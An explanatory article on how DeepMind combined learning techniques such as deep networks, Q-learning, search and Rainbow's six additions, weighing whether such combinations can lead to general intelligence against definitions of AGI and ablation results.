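# Combining learning methods at DeepMind, and whether combination can lead to general intelligence

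## What it means to combine learning methods, and the claim about general intelligence

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, started in London as DeepMind and took its present name in 2023. Since 2013 its researchers have built their best-known systems by combining techniques that had been developed separately. A technique here means a method of learning or deciding that can work alone or as part of a larger system. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined the older techniques of neural networks, reinforcement learning and search. Later systems added language models, models that learn to predict the physical world, and software tools.

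Some people take this record as evidence about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. They think the field already has all or nearly all of the parts and now has to combine them. Sceptics answer that most of these systems are specialised, and that a collection of specialised systems does not amount to a general one.

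### The parts

Nearly all these systems contain a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A deep network is one with many layers. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The main kinds of training differ in where the correction comes from.

In supervised learning, people supply the right answers. For example, a network can be trained on games between strong chess players to predict the move a player made in each position. In self-supervised learning, the right answer is already in the data, so nobody has to label it. A network can be trained this way to predict the next word of a sentence. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, without right answers to copy. A program can learn to play a video game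 this way from only the screen and the score.

A reinforcement learner usually ends up with a policy, a value function, or both. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action; in chess it might be a network that takes in the board and puts 30% on moving the knight and 5% on moving the queen. The value function is an estimate of the total future reward to be expected from a situation, and its usual definition is

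V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where s is the situation, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards on successive steps if the system follows its policy, E is the average over everything that chance might do, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 8.1. A close relative of V scores each action in a situation, and a system that has it can act by taking whichever action scores highest.

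Search means looking ahead through possible actions and their results before choosing one. A chess program examines a move, then the possible replies, then its own responses to those. This requires a way to predict the result of each action. In chess, the rules provide it. In a kitchen, where there are no written rules to use, a world model can provide it instead. A world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. For example, given a camera image and the action "push the cup left", it predicts an image with the cup nearer the edge of the table.

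A foundation model is a large network that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The most relevant one here is Google's Gemini, which can summarise a report and write a computer program.

### Four ways of joining them

The simplest way to combine two parts is to train them together with one loss. Suppose one part of a network reads the screen of a video game and another estimates how many points each joystick move will bring. Training uses errors in the estimate to correct both parts, so the part that reads the screen learns to pick out whatever matters for points. With two goals, the loss is usually a weighted sum, L = L₁ + cL₂. Somebody has to choose c, and a bad choice can make training neglect one of the goals. Joint training also requires that a small change in any weight produce a small, calculable change in the loss, so that corrections can pass back through the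 whole system. Ordinary networks meet this condition, but a web search does not.

Another way to combine methods is to have one part of a system make training data for another. For example, a slow search finds a good chess move, and a fast network then learns to pick that move without searching. Self-play, which means training a system on games against copies of itself, also works this way. The supply of data is nearly endless, and the data gets better as the player does. But something has to separate good data from bad. The rules of chess determine who won, but no similar rules determine whether an essay on the causes of the First World War is right, so a system that trains on its own essays may only reinforce its mistakes.

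Engineers can also keep the parts separate and let one call another at run time, as a language model calls a calculator. Neither part's weights change, so the system is easy to build and extend, but its success depends mostly on the part that makes the call. A language model gets no benefit from its calculator if it fails to identify a question that requires arithmetic. A more serious concern for general intelligence is how the system handles kinds of task that none of its tools cover.

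The last way is to combine several trained systems into one set of weights. The usual method is distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of one or more others. For example, one network can be trained to imitate ten programs that each play a different video game. Of the four arrangements, this one tests most directly whether skills help each other, because they have to share the same weights. The effect of learning one task on another is called transfer, which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. If the transfer is zero, the merged network is more convenient than the ten separate programs but no more general.

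Real systems mix these forms of combination. AlphaGo learned partly from games against itself and also called its networks during search. So the fact that a laboratory combined two techniques is weak evidence about generality until we know how it joined them and whether either part gained a new ability.

### Hassabis's version of the claim

On 10 March 2026, ten years after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis made the clearest recent statement of this claim. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote that combining Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and the use of specialised AI tools "will prove to be critical for AGI".

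Hassabis argues from the success of AlphaGo's methods outside Go. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements in a formal language, combined language models with the reinforcement learning and search of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, searches through computer programs much as AlphaGo searched through moves, and found a new way to multiply matrices. But Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized", and he thinks the largest scientific problems need a general system that can find connections between subjects. In his view, such a system would have to understand the physical world, which is why his team built Gemini to handle images, audio and video as well as text. It would also have to reason, and the latest Gemini models already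 use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It could also use specialized programs where they exist, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold for predicting protein structures.

The early steps of this argument have good evidence behind them, but the last has much less. The examples show that one family of methods can work in several fields. Each time, though, a team of researchers adapted the methods and built a new system. Self-generated training data also works best when a computer can check the result, as it can in mathematics and programming. The examples don't show whether one system could adapt to new fields by itself, and Hassabis states his view on that as a belief ("We think"). He also uses "world models" loosely. Strictly, a world model predicts the result of an action, but he is describing a foundation model that takes in many kinds of data to build up a picture of the world. A model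 might have a rich picture of the world and still be poor at predicting what happens when a robot lets go of a glass.

Hassabis calls his three ingredients "critical", but he does not claim that they are sufficient, and a few lines later he comes close to saying that they are not. He describes the most famous move of the Seoul match, move 37 of the second game, as a glimpse of creativity. It looked like a mistake to professional commentators and proved decisive. But he writes that true invention "will require something more": an AGI would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found a new strategy within it. His text therefore does not support the view that all the necessary ingredients are already known.

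Hassabis made this claim as head of the laboratory, in a piece celebrating its work, which is a reason to give it less weight. He has since handed over that job, in a change announced on 5 August 2026 (Okay and Yildirim, 2026, *Google appoints Turkish engineer as AI division senior vice president*). According to staff messages from Google's chief executive and Hassabis, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis), Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads Google DeepMind and oversees Gemini development and frontier research. Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continues to advise on models and research. The change probably matters little for the claim, because Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years, started its deep learning team and led work on the deep Q-network, an early and influential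 example of combining techniques.

### How much the claim asserts

It is worth separating three claims that people tend to run together.

The strong claim is that existing techniques are enough for AGI if combined properly. This claim allows for more computing power and data, since neither is a new technique. The middle claim is that existing techniques are enough when combined with one or two new ones. The weak claim is that combination is necessary, but that most of the work would still remain.

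Different evidence bears on each claim. Finding a single ability that no combination of known techniques can produce would refute the strong claim but not the other two. The weak claim is false only if one technique is enough for general intelligence, for example training a network only to predict the next word. DeepMind's record of successfully combining methods is equally consistent with all three claims, so on its own it can't show which is right. Hassabis's reference to "something more" means he does not hold the strong claim, at least if AGI includes invention. It does not show which of the other two he holds, because he doesn't estimate how much is missing.

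A weakness of the middle claim is that there is no agreed way to count techniques. Most new methods rearrange old ones and add one trick. For example, giving a language model a lasting memory by regularly retraining it on its own notes could count as a new technique or as a combination of two old ones. Someone who counts generously can therefore defend the middle claim against almost any result. The best protection is to fix a date, such as March 2026, and ask whether a given method was already in use by then.

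When GPT-3 was the language model people argued about, a data scientist wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she was fairly sure deep learning alone would not lead to AGI. A reader asked how sure she was, and what she thought of combining massive self-supervised learning, some form of memory, automatically generated tasks, training across large populations of agents, and self-play. The reader thought it plausible enough that this combination would be sufficient to deserve attention, but did not claim to know it would work. The data scientist replied that hers was a gut feeling, and asked whether, in the reader's experience, adding complexity and chaining models together improved quality and generality, and in which domains. Her own intuition was the opposite, especially for language.

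Neither offered evidence, and I suspect they were partly talking past each other... 

Most of the methods on the reader's list shape a network during training. "Chaining models together" describes separate models that pass their outputs along at run time, where each model can add its own errors. The reader and the data scientist could well both be right, the reader about training and the data scientist about chains.

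In *All of Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen's Comments + Replies*, Hyvärinen first held that general intelligence could not come from a single source of data such as text, however much of it there was. She later allowed that a model might learn from text and then connect its words to real things by interacting with people, which would combine two kinds of learning.

### Two definitions of AGI

How hard any of these claims is to satisfy depends on what counts as AGI. Sharma reports in *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO* that Hassabis, speaking at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, defined it as a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including creativity and long-term planning. He said a truly general system should also be consistent. Systems that win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad can still get elementary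 sums wrong if the question is posed in an unusual way.

His colleagues had earlier proposed a graded definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill) and on generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). Their table, in the version of June 2024, looks like this in outline:

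| Level | Performance | Examples of narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Image generators such as DALL-E 2 | None yet |
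| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo; the chess computer Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero; the chess program Stockfish | None yet |

In a September 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues renamed level 4 "Exceptional". They regard "Competent AGI" as the closest match to many older ideas of AGI. To reach it, a system must perform at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It does not have to perform physical tasks. They decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most", but they expect it to be very high and probably short of 100%.

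DeepMind's famous combinations are at the bottom of the narrow column, where performance is highest, while the language models in the general column are at level 1. By 2024, combining techniques had greatly improved performance on narrow tasks, but it was still unclear whether it could widen the range of tasks one system could do. The general column is dated, however. Its assessment of language models is from September 2023, when their mathematics was put at the "Emerging" level. In 2025, as Hassabis recounts, an advanced version of Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach that drew on AlphaGo. There, a general model became better at a specific subject by using methods from an older specialist system, which is more relevant to the question of general intelligence than another superhuman game player would be.

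The choice of definition changes what a combination has to achieve. Under Hassabis's definition, a system that lacks even one ability fails, so the combination must close every gap. The bar for creativity is also very high, since hardly any individual has invented a game as good as Go. Under the graded definition, a system can have a few real weaknesses and still qualify as "Competent AGI". The strong claim is therefore much easier to defend under the graded definition, and two people who disagree about whether existing techniques suffice should first check that they mean the same thing by AGI.

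Morris and colleagues also insist on judging a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it, so a single network and a bundle of fifty programs get the same rating if they perform equally well. DeepMind's later proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), develops this approach. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This is stricter than "Competent AGI" in one respect, because falling behind people on any one faculty shows that the system lacks human generality. It is more lenient in another, because it compares the system with adults in general, while Morris and colleagues use people skilled at the task.

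Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that manages its context, memory, tools and repeated calls, much as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. And if a system can search the internet during a test of historical memory, the test measures searching instead. Their partial remedy is to give the human participants the same tools. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show whether a high score came from the model or its tools, which we would need to know to judge a combination.

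Some of the tests are not ready either. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in existing benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a public competition alongside it on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, to build the missing evaluations.

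## Deep learning joined to reinforcement learning: the deep Q-network

The deep Q-network (DQN) is a program that learns to play video games from the picture on the screen and the score. It combines a deep network with Q-learning, an older reinforcement learning method. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) first demonstrated it on seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. DeepMind published a fuller version in the journal *Nature* in February 2015, with results on 49 games.

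In 1992 TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, combined a neural network with reinforcement learning. It learned by playing about a million games against itself and became roughly as good as the best human players. According to *DQN and Atari Games*, a lecture at Duke University (Parr, 2025), many researchers tried the same combination on other problems over the next 20 years, but they often got bad policies or weights that grew towards infinity. Many people decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice expose a program to a wide variety of positions. Most of the field went back to simpler methods that add up features chosen by hand.

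### From the screen to the joystick

An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours. The DQN converts each frame to greyscale, then shrinks and crops it to 84 × 84 pixels. It stacks the last four frames because a single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

The stack goes into a convolutional network, a deep network that checks for the same small patterns at every position in a picture. In the 2013 version, the first layer has 16 pattern detectors, each covering 8 × 8 pixels. The second has 32 that pick out patterns in the first layer's output, and a third layer combines information from the whole screen. The network then outputs one number for each of the 4 to 18 joystick moves a game allows. Each number estimates the total future reward if the program makes that move and plays as well as possible afterwards.

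The program usually makes the move with the highest number, but sometimes it moves at random to gather data on moves it currently rates low. In the 2013 version, the share of random moves fell from 100% at the start of training to 10% after a million frames. The program repeats its move for four frames, then stores a record of the old screens, the move, the reward and the new screens. It then draws 32 records at random from its memory of the last million frames and uses them to adjust the weights.

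Mnih and colleagues used the same network layout and settings for all seven games, except that the program looked at every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the game's blinking lasers were invisible at every fourth frame. During training, they also counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. This allowed the same settings to work in games with very different scoring, but the program could not distinguish a large gain from a small one.

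### One update

Q-learning takes its name from Q(s, a), the value of making move a in situation s. If these values are correct, they must agree from one step to the next:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the reward for the move, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the possible next moves a′. This is the Bellman equation. It means that a move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move after it. Q-learning starts with wrong values and repeatedly moves the left side towards the right. In the DQN, the loss is the squared gap between the two, averaged over the sampled records:

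L(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

where θ is the network's weights and θ⁻ is an older copy of them.

Suppose a move earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the network's best value for the next situation is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95. If the network's current estimate for the move is 4, the error is 1.95 and the loss is about 3.8. Training changes the weights so that the estimate rises a little from 4 towards 5.95. If the move had ended the game, there would be no next situation and the target would be just 1.

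Only the 1 in this target comes from the game, while the other 4.95 comes from the network's own estimate of what happens next. Researchers call this bootstrapping. It lets the program learn from every move without waiting for the game to end, but a mistake in one estimate can spread to others.

### Why the plain combination is unstable

Q-learning converges on the right values if it keeps a separate number in a table for every situation and move. This is impractical for Atari, because it would have to learn about each sequence of screens separately. A network generalises from one screen to similar ones, but this also means that correcting one estimate changes many others. In his conference tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Silver, one of the DQN's designers, gives two reasons why Q-learning diverges with neural networks: the samples are correlated, and the targets move.

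The samples are correlated because successive frames of a game are nearly identical, whereas most deep learning methods assume independent examples. The program's choices also affect what data it learns from. In an example from Mnih and colleagues, when the program's best move is to go left, most of its new data comes from the left side of the screen. If the best move switches to the right, the data switches too, and the program can get stuck in a bad policy or diverge.

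A small example shows the trouble with moving targets. Suppose one situation always leads to a second, after which the game ends. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The network has a single weight, w, and estimates the first value as w and the second as 2w. If w is 1, the first estimate is 1 and its target is 0.99 × 2, or 1.98, so training raises w. When w reaches 1.1, the target is about 2.18, and the error has grown from 0.98 to 1.08. If training uses only the first situation, w grows without limit. If it uses both equally, training on the second situation, whose target is 0, brings w back down.

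Three things combine to cause this failure. The estimates share a weight, the program bootstraps, and the training data doesn't match the way of playing that the program is learning about. Researchers call the last of these off-policy learning, and the combination the "deadly triad". *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) notes that the DQN learned many games despite having all three. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, divergence occurs fundamentally because bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise a fixed objective. In supervised learning, a falling loss means progress because the right answers are fixed, but in Q-learning with a network, each change to the weights can change the answers too.

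### Two parts to hold the others together

Experience replay, in which the DQN stores past moves and learns from random samples of them, mainly addresses the problem of correlated data. The samples mix moments from many different games, and the data changes only slowly when the preferred move changes. The program can also learn from each record many times. However, earlier versions of the network chose most of the stored moves, so the learning has to be off-policy, which is one of the three ingredients of the deadly triad.

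The 2015 version dealt with the moving targets by adding a target network, a second copy of the network that the program uses only to calculate targets and refreshes only at intervals. Between refreshes, a target of 5.95 stays at 5.95 however the main network changes, so training is briefly like supervised learning. This makes runaway growth less likely but does not rule it out. In the example with one weight, a target network would only slow the growth, because every refresh would raise the target again. Parr notes that the DQN still has no guarantee of stability.

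DeepMind tested what each part contributed by training the DQN on five games with replay and the target network switched on or off. Parr reproduces the scores from Silver's slides:

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7447 | 4103 | 2868 | 1453 |
| Seaquest | 2894 | 823 | 1003 | 276 |
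| Space Invaders | 1089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

Without replay or the target network, the program was barely better at Breakout than random play, which scored 1.2 in the 2013 tests. Replay alone helped more than the target network alone in every game except Seaquest, where the two together scored nearly three times as much as either alone. These runs lasted 10 million frames, a fifth as many as the main runs, so the gaps might have been different after full training.

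Experience replay and the target network let the deep network and Q-learning work together. Without them, the combination played poorly, even though each technique worked separately. This offers a mixed lesson for the claim that existing techniques are enough for AGI if combined properly. In 2012, deep networks, Q-learning and experience replay all existed. Someone who said then that known techniques could learn Atari games from pixels would have been right, or nearly right if the target network counts as a new technique. But 20 years of failures with similar techniques would have looked like good evidence against them. A long run of failed combinations is therefore weaker evidence that a technique is missing than it seems. However, knowing that all the necessary techniques exist isn't enough to predict how much work it will take to combine them, and in this case much faster computers probably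 helped too.

Researchers have since found other ways to keep the combination stable. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a post on DeepMind's website, Silver (2016) describes running many copies of the program in parallel, which gives varied data without a replay memory. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, analysed when an update shrinks errors in the estimates and when it can magnify them. They used the analysis to build a version that stably controlled simulated bodies without a target network.

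*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) goes further, proving that methods of this kind can converge without either of the parts DeepMind added in 2013 and 2015, as long as the network has suitable regularisation, such as layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside each layer to a standard scale. The resulting algorithm also plays many games in parallel. It is competitive on Atari with *Rainbow* (2017), which added six improvements to the DQN, and can run up to 50 times faster than the original DQN.

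### Results on the games

In 2013, the DQN beat an expert human player at three of the seven games. It averaged 168 points at Breakout, against 31 for the expert, and also won at Enduro and Pong. It was far behind at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Seaquest. At Seaquest, it averaged 1,705 points against the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attribute the gap in these three games to the need for strategies that extend over long periods.

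*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that the 2015 version did better than previous machine learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On more than half of the 49, it reached over 75% of the level of a professional games tester. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and knock out bricks.

These percentages set random play at 0 and the human tester at 100:

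100 × (DQN score − random score) / (human score − random score)

For the 2013 scores, the formula gives about 560% for Breakout and 6% for Seaquest. The later results, charted in Silver's post, varied even more, from 2539% for Video Pinball to 0% for Montezuma's Revenge. An average over all the games would mostly reflect a few very high scores, so the number of games above a given level is a better measure of breadth.

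Montezuma's Revenge is hard because the player must do many things correctly before scoring at all. The DQN explores by making random moves, which rarely produce a long correct sequence. If the first reward required ten particular choices in a row from 18 possible moves, random play would find it about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Until then every reward is 0, so the updates contain no information about which moves are better. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, started training games from points that human players had reached, which meant people had done part of the exploring. Scores improved substantially at Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, another game with rare rewards.

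The DQN also needed far more practice than a person. Parr puts its training at 50 million frames per game. Because the program looked at only every fourth frame, this is about 200 million frames of play, or 38 days without a break. The human expert in the 2013 tests had played each game for about two hours. The comparison is a little unfair, since people have years of experience with moving objects before they play, and, as Kumaran and Hassabis observe, someone new to Breakout already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall. But using old knowledge in a new task is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence, and the DQN started every game from scratch.

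### A general algorithm and a general system

Kumaran and Hassabis called the DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent". This is a fair description of the algorithm, because the team chose its settings by informal trials on five games and then used them unchanged on all 49. But the team trained a separate network for each game. Hanna, in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that the network trained on Breakout cannot play Pong, even though both games involve hitting a ball with a paddle. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

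The DQN was a general algorithm, at least within Atari games, but it had to be run again for each game. It therefore produced 49 specialised systems rather than one general system that could do many tasks with what it had already learned. Silver's tutorial set the more ambitious goal of "a single agent which can solve any human-level task" and gave a formula for it, "RL + DL = general intelligence", where RL is reinforcement learning and DL is deep learning. He reasoned that reinforcement learning defines the objective and deep learning provides the mechanism. The Atari results support the idea that this combination can learn many different tasks, but they are weak evidence for the formula because no single DQN played all the games.

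A defender of the formula could reply that we should judge the algorithm, since people also have to learn Pong. Morris and colleagues count learning new skills as one of the abilities a general system needs, and the DQN's algorithm could learn a new game without any redesign. This reply has some force, but a person who learns Pong after Breakout can still play Breakout, and probably learns Pong faster because of that earlier practice. By 2016 DeepMind could train one network on several Atari games, but a shared network is evidence of this kind of learning only if practice at one game helps with another.

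## Many improvements put into one game-playing agent

After the deep Q-network (DQN), researchers published many improvements to it, usually testing each on its own. In 2017 Matteo Hessel and nine colleagues at DeepMind combined six of them in one program called Rainbow. Their paper, *Rainbow*, is probably the most direct test of whether the gains from separately developed improvements add up.

The six additions were well suited to combination because they all modify the same algorithm and Hessel and colleagues chose them to address different faults. Each had also already raised scores on Atari games, which were used to test the combined program. If these additions had failed to work together, combining less similar techniques would have looked unpromising.

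### The six additions

Double Q-learning reduces the DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of moves. The DQN's target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often too high by chance. Suppose two moves are both worth 5, and the network's estimate of each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four, so on average it is 5.5. In double Q-learning, the main network picks the move, and the target network, an older copy that the DQN already keeps, estimates its value. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average would be 5 again. In practice the errors are related, so some of the bias remains.

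Prioritised replay changes which stored records the program practises on. The DQN draws its records with equal probability, so it spends much of its time on moments it already predicts well. Prioritised replay draws each record with a probability proportional to its last error raised to a power. Rainbow uses a power of 0.5, so a record with an error of 4 comes up twice as often as a record with an error of 1. But a record whose outcome depends on chance can keep a high priority when the program has little left to learn from it.

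A duelling network separates how good a situation is from how much the choice of move matters. When the ball in Breakout is far from the paddle, every move is worth about the same, but the DQN still estimates each one separately. The duelling network estimates one value V for the situation and an advantage A for each move, then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A over all moves)

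If V is 10 and three moves have advantages of 1, −1 and 3, the average advantage is 1, so the moves are worth 10, 8 and 12. What the network learns about V from one move improves its estimates for the other moves.

Multi-step targets spread information about a reward faster. In the DQN, a reward first changes the estimate for the move just before it, and only later updates pass the change further back. Rainbow counts the actual rewards over three steps before it relies on an estimate:

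r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ max Q(s₃, a′)

where s₃ is the situation three steps later. The target then depends less on the network's own guesses. It depends more on luck during those three steps, and on moves that an older version of the program chose.

Distributional learning replaces the single estimate of future reward with a probability for each of many possible totals. One move might always lead to 5 points, and another to 0 or 10 with equal chance. The DQN would value both at 5, but a distributional network can assign them different probabilities. Rainbow uses 51 totals, evenly spaced from −10 to +10. It still picks the move with the highest average, so any benefit must come from better learning, not from a preference for safe or risky moves.

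The last addition, noisy networks, replaces the random moves that worked so badly for the DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. A noisy network adds random amounts to its weights, and training adjusts how much effect this noise has. The network can learn to ignore the noise in familiar situations while still varying its play in others.

### Fitting the parts together

Most of the changes were needed because distributional learning doesn't use a single number for each move, as the other methods did. For the multi-step target, Hessel and colleagues took the whole distribution for the situation three steps later, shrank it by γ³ and shifted it by the rewards collected on the way. For double Q-learning, the main network picked the move with the highest average, and the target network supplied that move's distribution. The duelling network produced 51 numbers for the situation and 51 more for each move,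 and combined them separately for each possible total.

Prioritised replay needed a new measure of error. A distributional network learns by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the target distribution. Rainbow also uses this KL loss to set the priorities. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this may work better when outcomes depend on chance. For the move that leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, an estimate of 5 is right on average but misses every result by 5, so the record would keep a high priority under the old measure. The KL loss can fall from about 3.9, when the network spreads its probability evenly over the 51 totals, to about 0.7, when it has learned that only two of them occur.

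Each part also brought its own settings, and there were too many combinations to search in full. The team started from each method's published values and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand, in turn. For example, they tried targets of one, three and five steps and kept three because it did best by the end of training. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the DQN's and switched to a newer optimiser, the procedure that turns calculated corrections into changes in the weights.

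The final settings are the same for every game, as with the DQN. A part that seemed useless under these settings might have been useful under others.

### How far the gains added up

Hessel and colleagues trained Rainbow for 200 million frames on each game and compared its median human-normalised score with those of earlier programs. The median is the score on the middle game of the 57 when they are ranked by score, again with random play at 0% and a human expert at 100%. Hessel and colleagues tested each program from the usual start of a game and also from points that human experts had reached.

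| Program | Median, usual starts | Median, human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| DQN with double Q-learning | 117% | 110% |
| DQN with noisy networks | 118% | 102% |
| DQN with double Q-learning and prioritised replay | 140% | 128% |
| DQN with double Q-learning and a duelling network | 151% | 117% |
| DQN with distributional learning | 164% | 125% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow matched DQN's best result after 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. It passed the best result of every earlier program within 44 million frames. It did better than the earlier programs both on games where they were already strong and on games where they were far below human level. Its lower score from human starts suggests it had partly learned routines that work only from positions it usually reaches.

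The separate gains overlap, however. Double Q-learning raised the DQN's median by 38 points, noisy networks by 39 and distributional learning by 85. Prioritised replay added 23 points to double Q-learning, and a duelling network added 34. These gains total 219 points, which would take the DQN from 79% to 298% even before counting multi-step targets, but Rainbow reached 223%. The comparison is rough because medians don't strictly add and several of the scores come from earlier publications, but it suggests that combining the methods gained much more than any one of them alone, though well below the sum of their separate gains.

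### Removing one part at a time

Hessel and colleagues ran six ablations to measure what each part contributed. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse or better the rest performs.

Prioritised replay and multi-step targets mattered most. Removing either one made Rainbow worse on 53 of the 57 games. Distributional learning came next. Removing it made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, but after that the version without it fell behind, mainly on games where the program was already near or above human level. Removing noisy networks lowered the median score and badly hurt performance on several games, but slightly improved it on others.

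The other two parts mattered little once the rest were present. Removing the duelling network hardly changed the median. It seemed to help a little on games where Rainbow was far above human level and to harm a little on games where Rainbow was weak. Removing double Q-learning also had a limited effect, which was helpful or harmful depending on the game. The paper's discussion claims clear benefits for "all but one of the components", which slightly overstates these results.

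The team investigated why double Q-learning had become unimportant. Rainbow's distributions stop at +10, but the true totals were often higher, so the program tended to underestimate them. The team thinks this cap counteracts the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct. If so, distributional learning was also reducing overestimation by accident, and double Q-learning might become useful again if the distributions covered a wider range. The importance of a part therefore depends on the rest of the system, including small details such as the maximum total it can represent.

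This is also why six ablations cannot show how the parts work together. Six parts that can each be present or absent allow 2⁶, or 64, versions. Hessel and colleagues ran seven of them as variants of Rainbow: the full program and the six with one part missing. The DQN and the five partial combinations in the table bring the total to 13, though some of their settings differed. Removing one part shows only what it adds to the other five. If two parts repair the same fault, removing either will do little damage, and both will look dispensable. Double Q-learning and the duelling network each looked nearly dispensable, but none of the 13 versions shows how Rainbow would do without both.

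Computing time explains much of the gap. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimate that training takes five days per game on one graphics processor. With 57 games and five repetitions of each to average out luck, one version takes 34,200 processor-hours, before any tuning. At the same rate, all 64 versions would take about 250 processor-years.

They therefore repeated the study on much smaller problems: four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and miniature versions of five Atari games. They could then run each version 100 times on the control tasks and ten times on the miniature games. They added each part on its own to the DQN, as well as removing it from Rainbow. All six together still made the best program overall, which is good evidence that the original result holds beyond full-size Atari games. But adding distributional learning to the DQN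 sometimes lowered the score, as in miniature Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes raised the score, as in miniature Seaquest.

Obando-Ceron and Castro also changed the DQN's loss, which is normally a version of squared error that gives less weight to large errors. With plain squared error and the newer optimiser, the DQN did much better on every small task, and on some it beat the full Rainbow. This pairing was also far better than the DQN's original loss and optimiser on 60 full-size Atari games. With the old optimiser, though, the original loss tended to be better. Rainbow had also switched to the newer optimiser, so part of its lead over the DQN may come from a change that is not on the list of six.

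### Six more additions

Rainbow left out many other improvements. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) at the University of Southampton added six of them in *Beyond The Rainbow*, and designed the resulting program to train on a desktop computer. The most important was the Impala network, a deeper image-processing network than the DQN's. The program also plays 64 copies of a game in parallel and uses a pooling layer, which condenses the network's representation of the screen. Another addition keeps the signals in the network from growing too much.

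The remaining two additions replaced parts of Rainbow. A newer form of distributional learning replaced the 51 fixed totals, which removed the cap at +10. Munchausen learning lowers the reward for moves that are unlikely under the program's current policy. It also averages over the next moves instead of taking the maximum, which makes double Q-learning unnecessary. Obando-Ceron and Castro had already tried to combine Munchausen learning with Rainbow's versions of distributional learning and double Q-learning, and failed in both cases. So adding some techniques can mean removing others, even within one family of methods.

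The new program matched or beat human experts on 52 of 60 Atari games after less than 12 hours of training per game. On a scale where human level is 1, the average of the middle half of its scores (the interquartile mean) was 7.4, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow.

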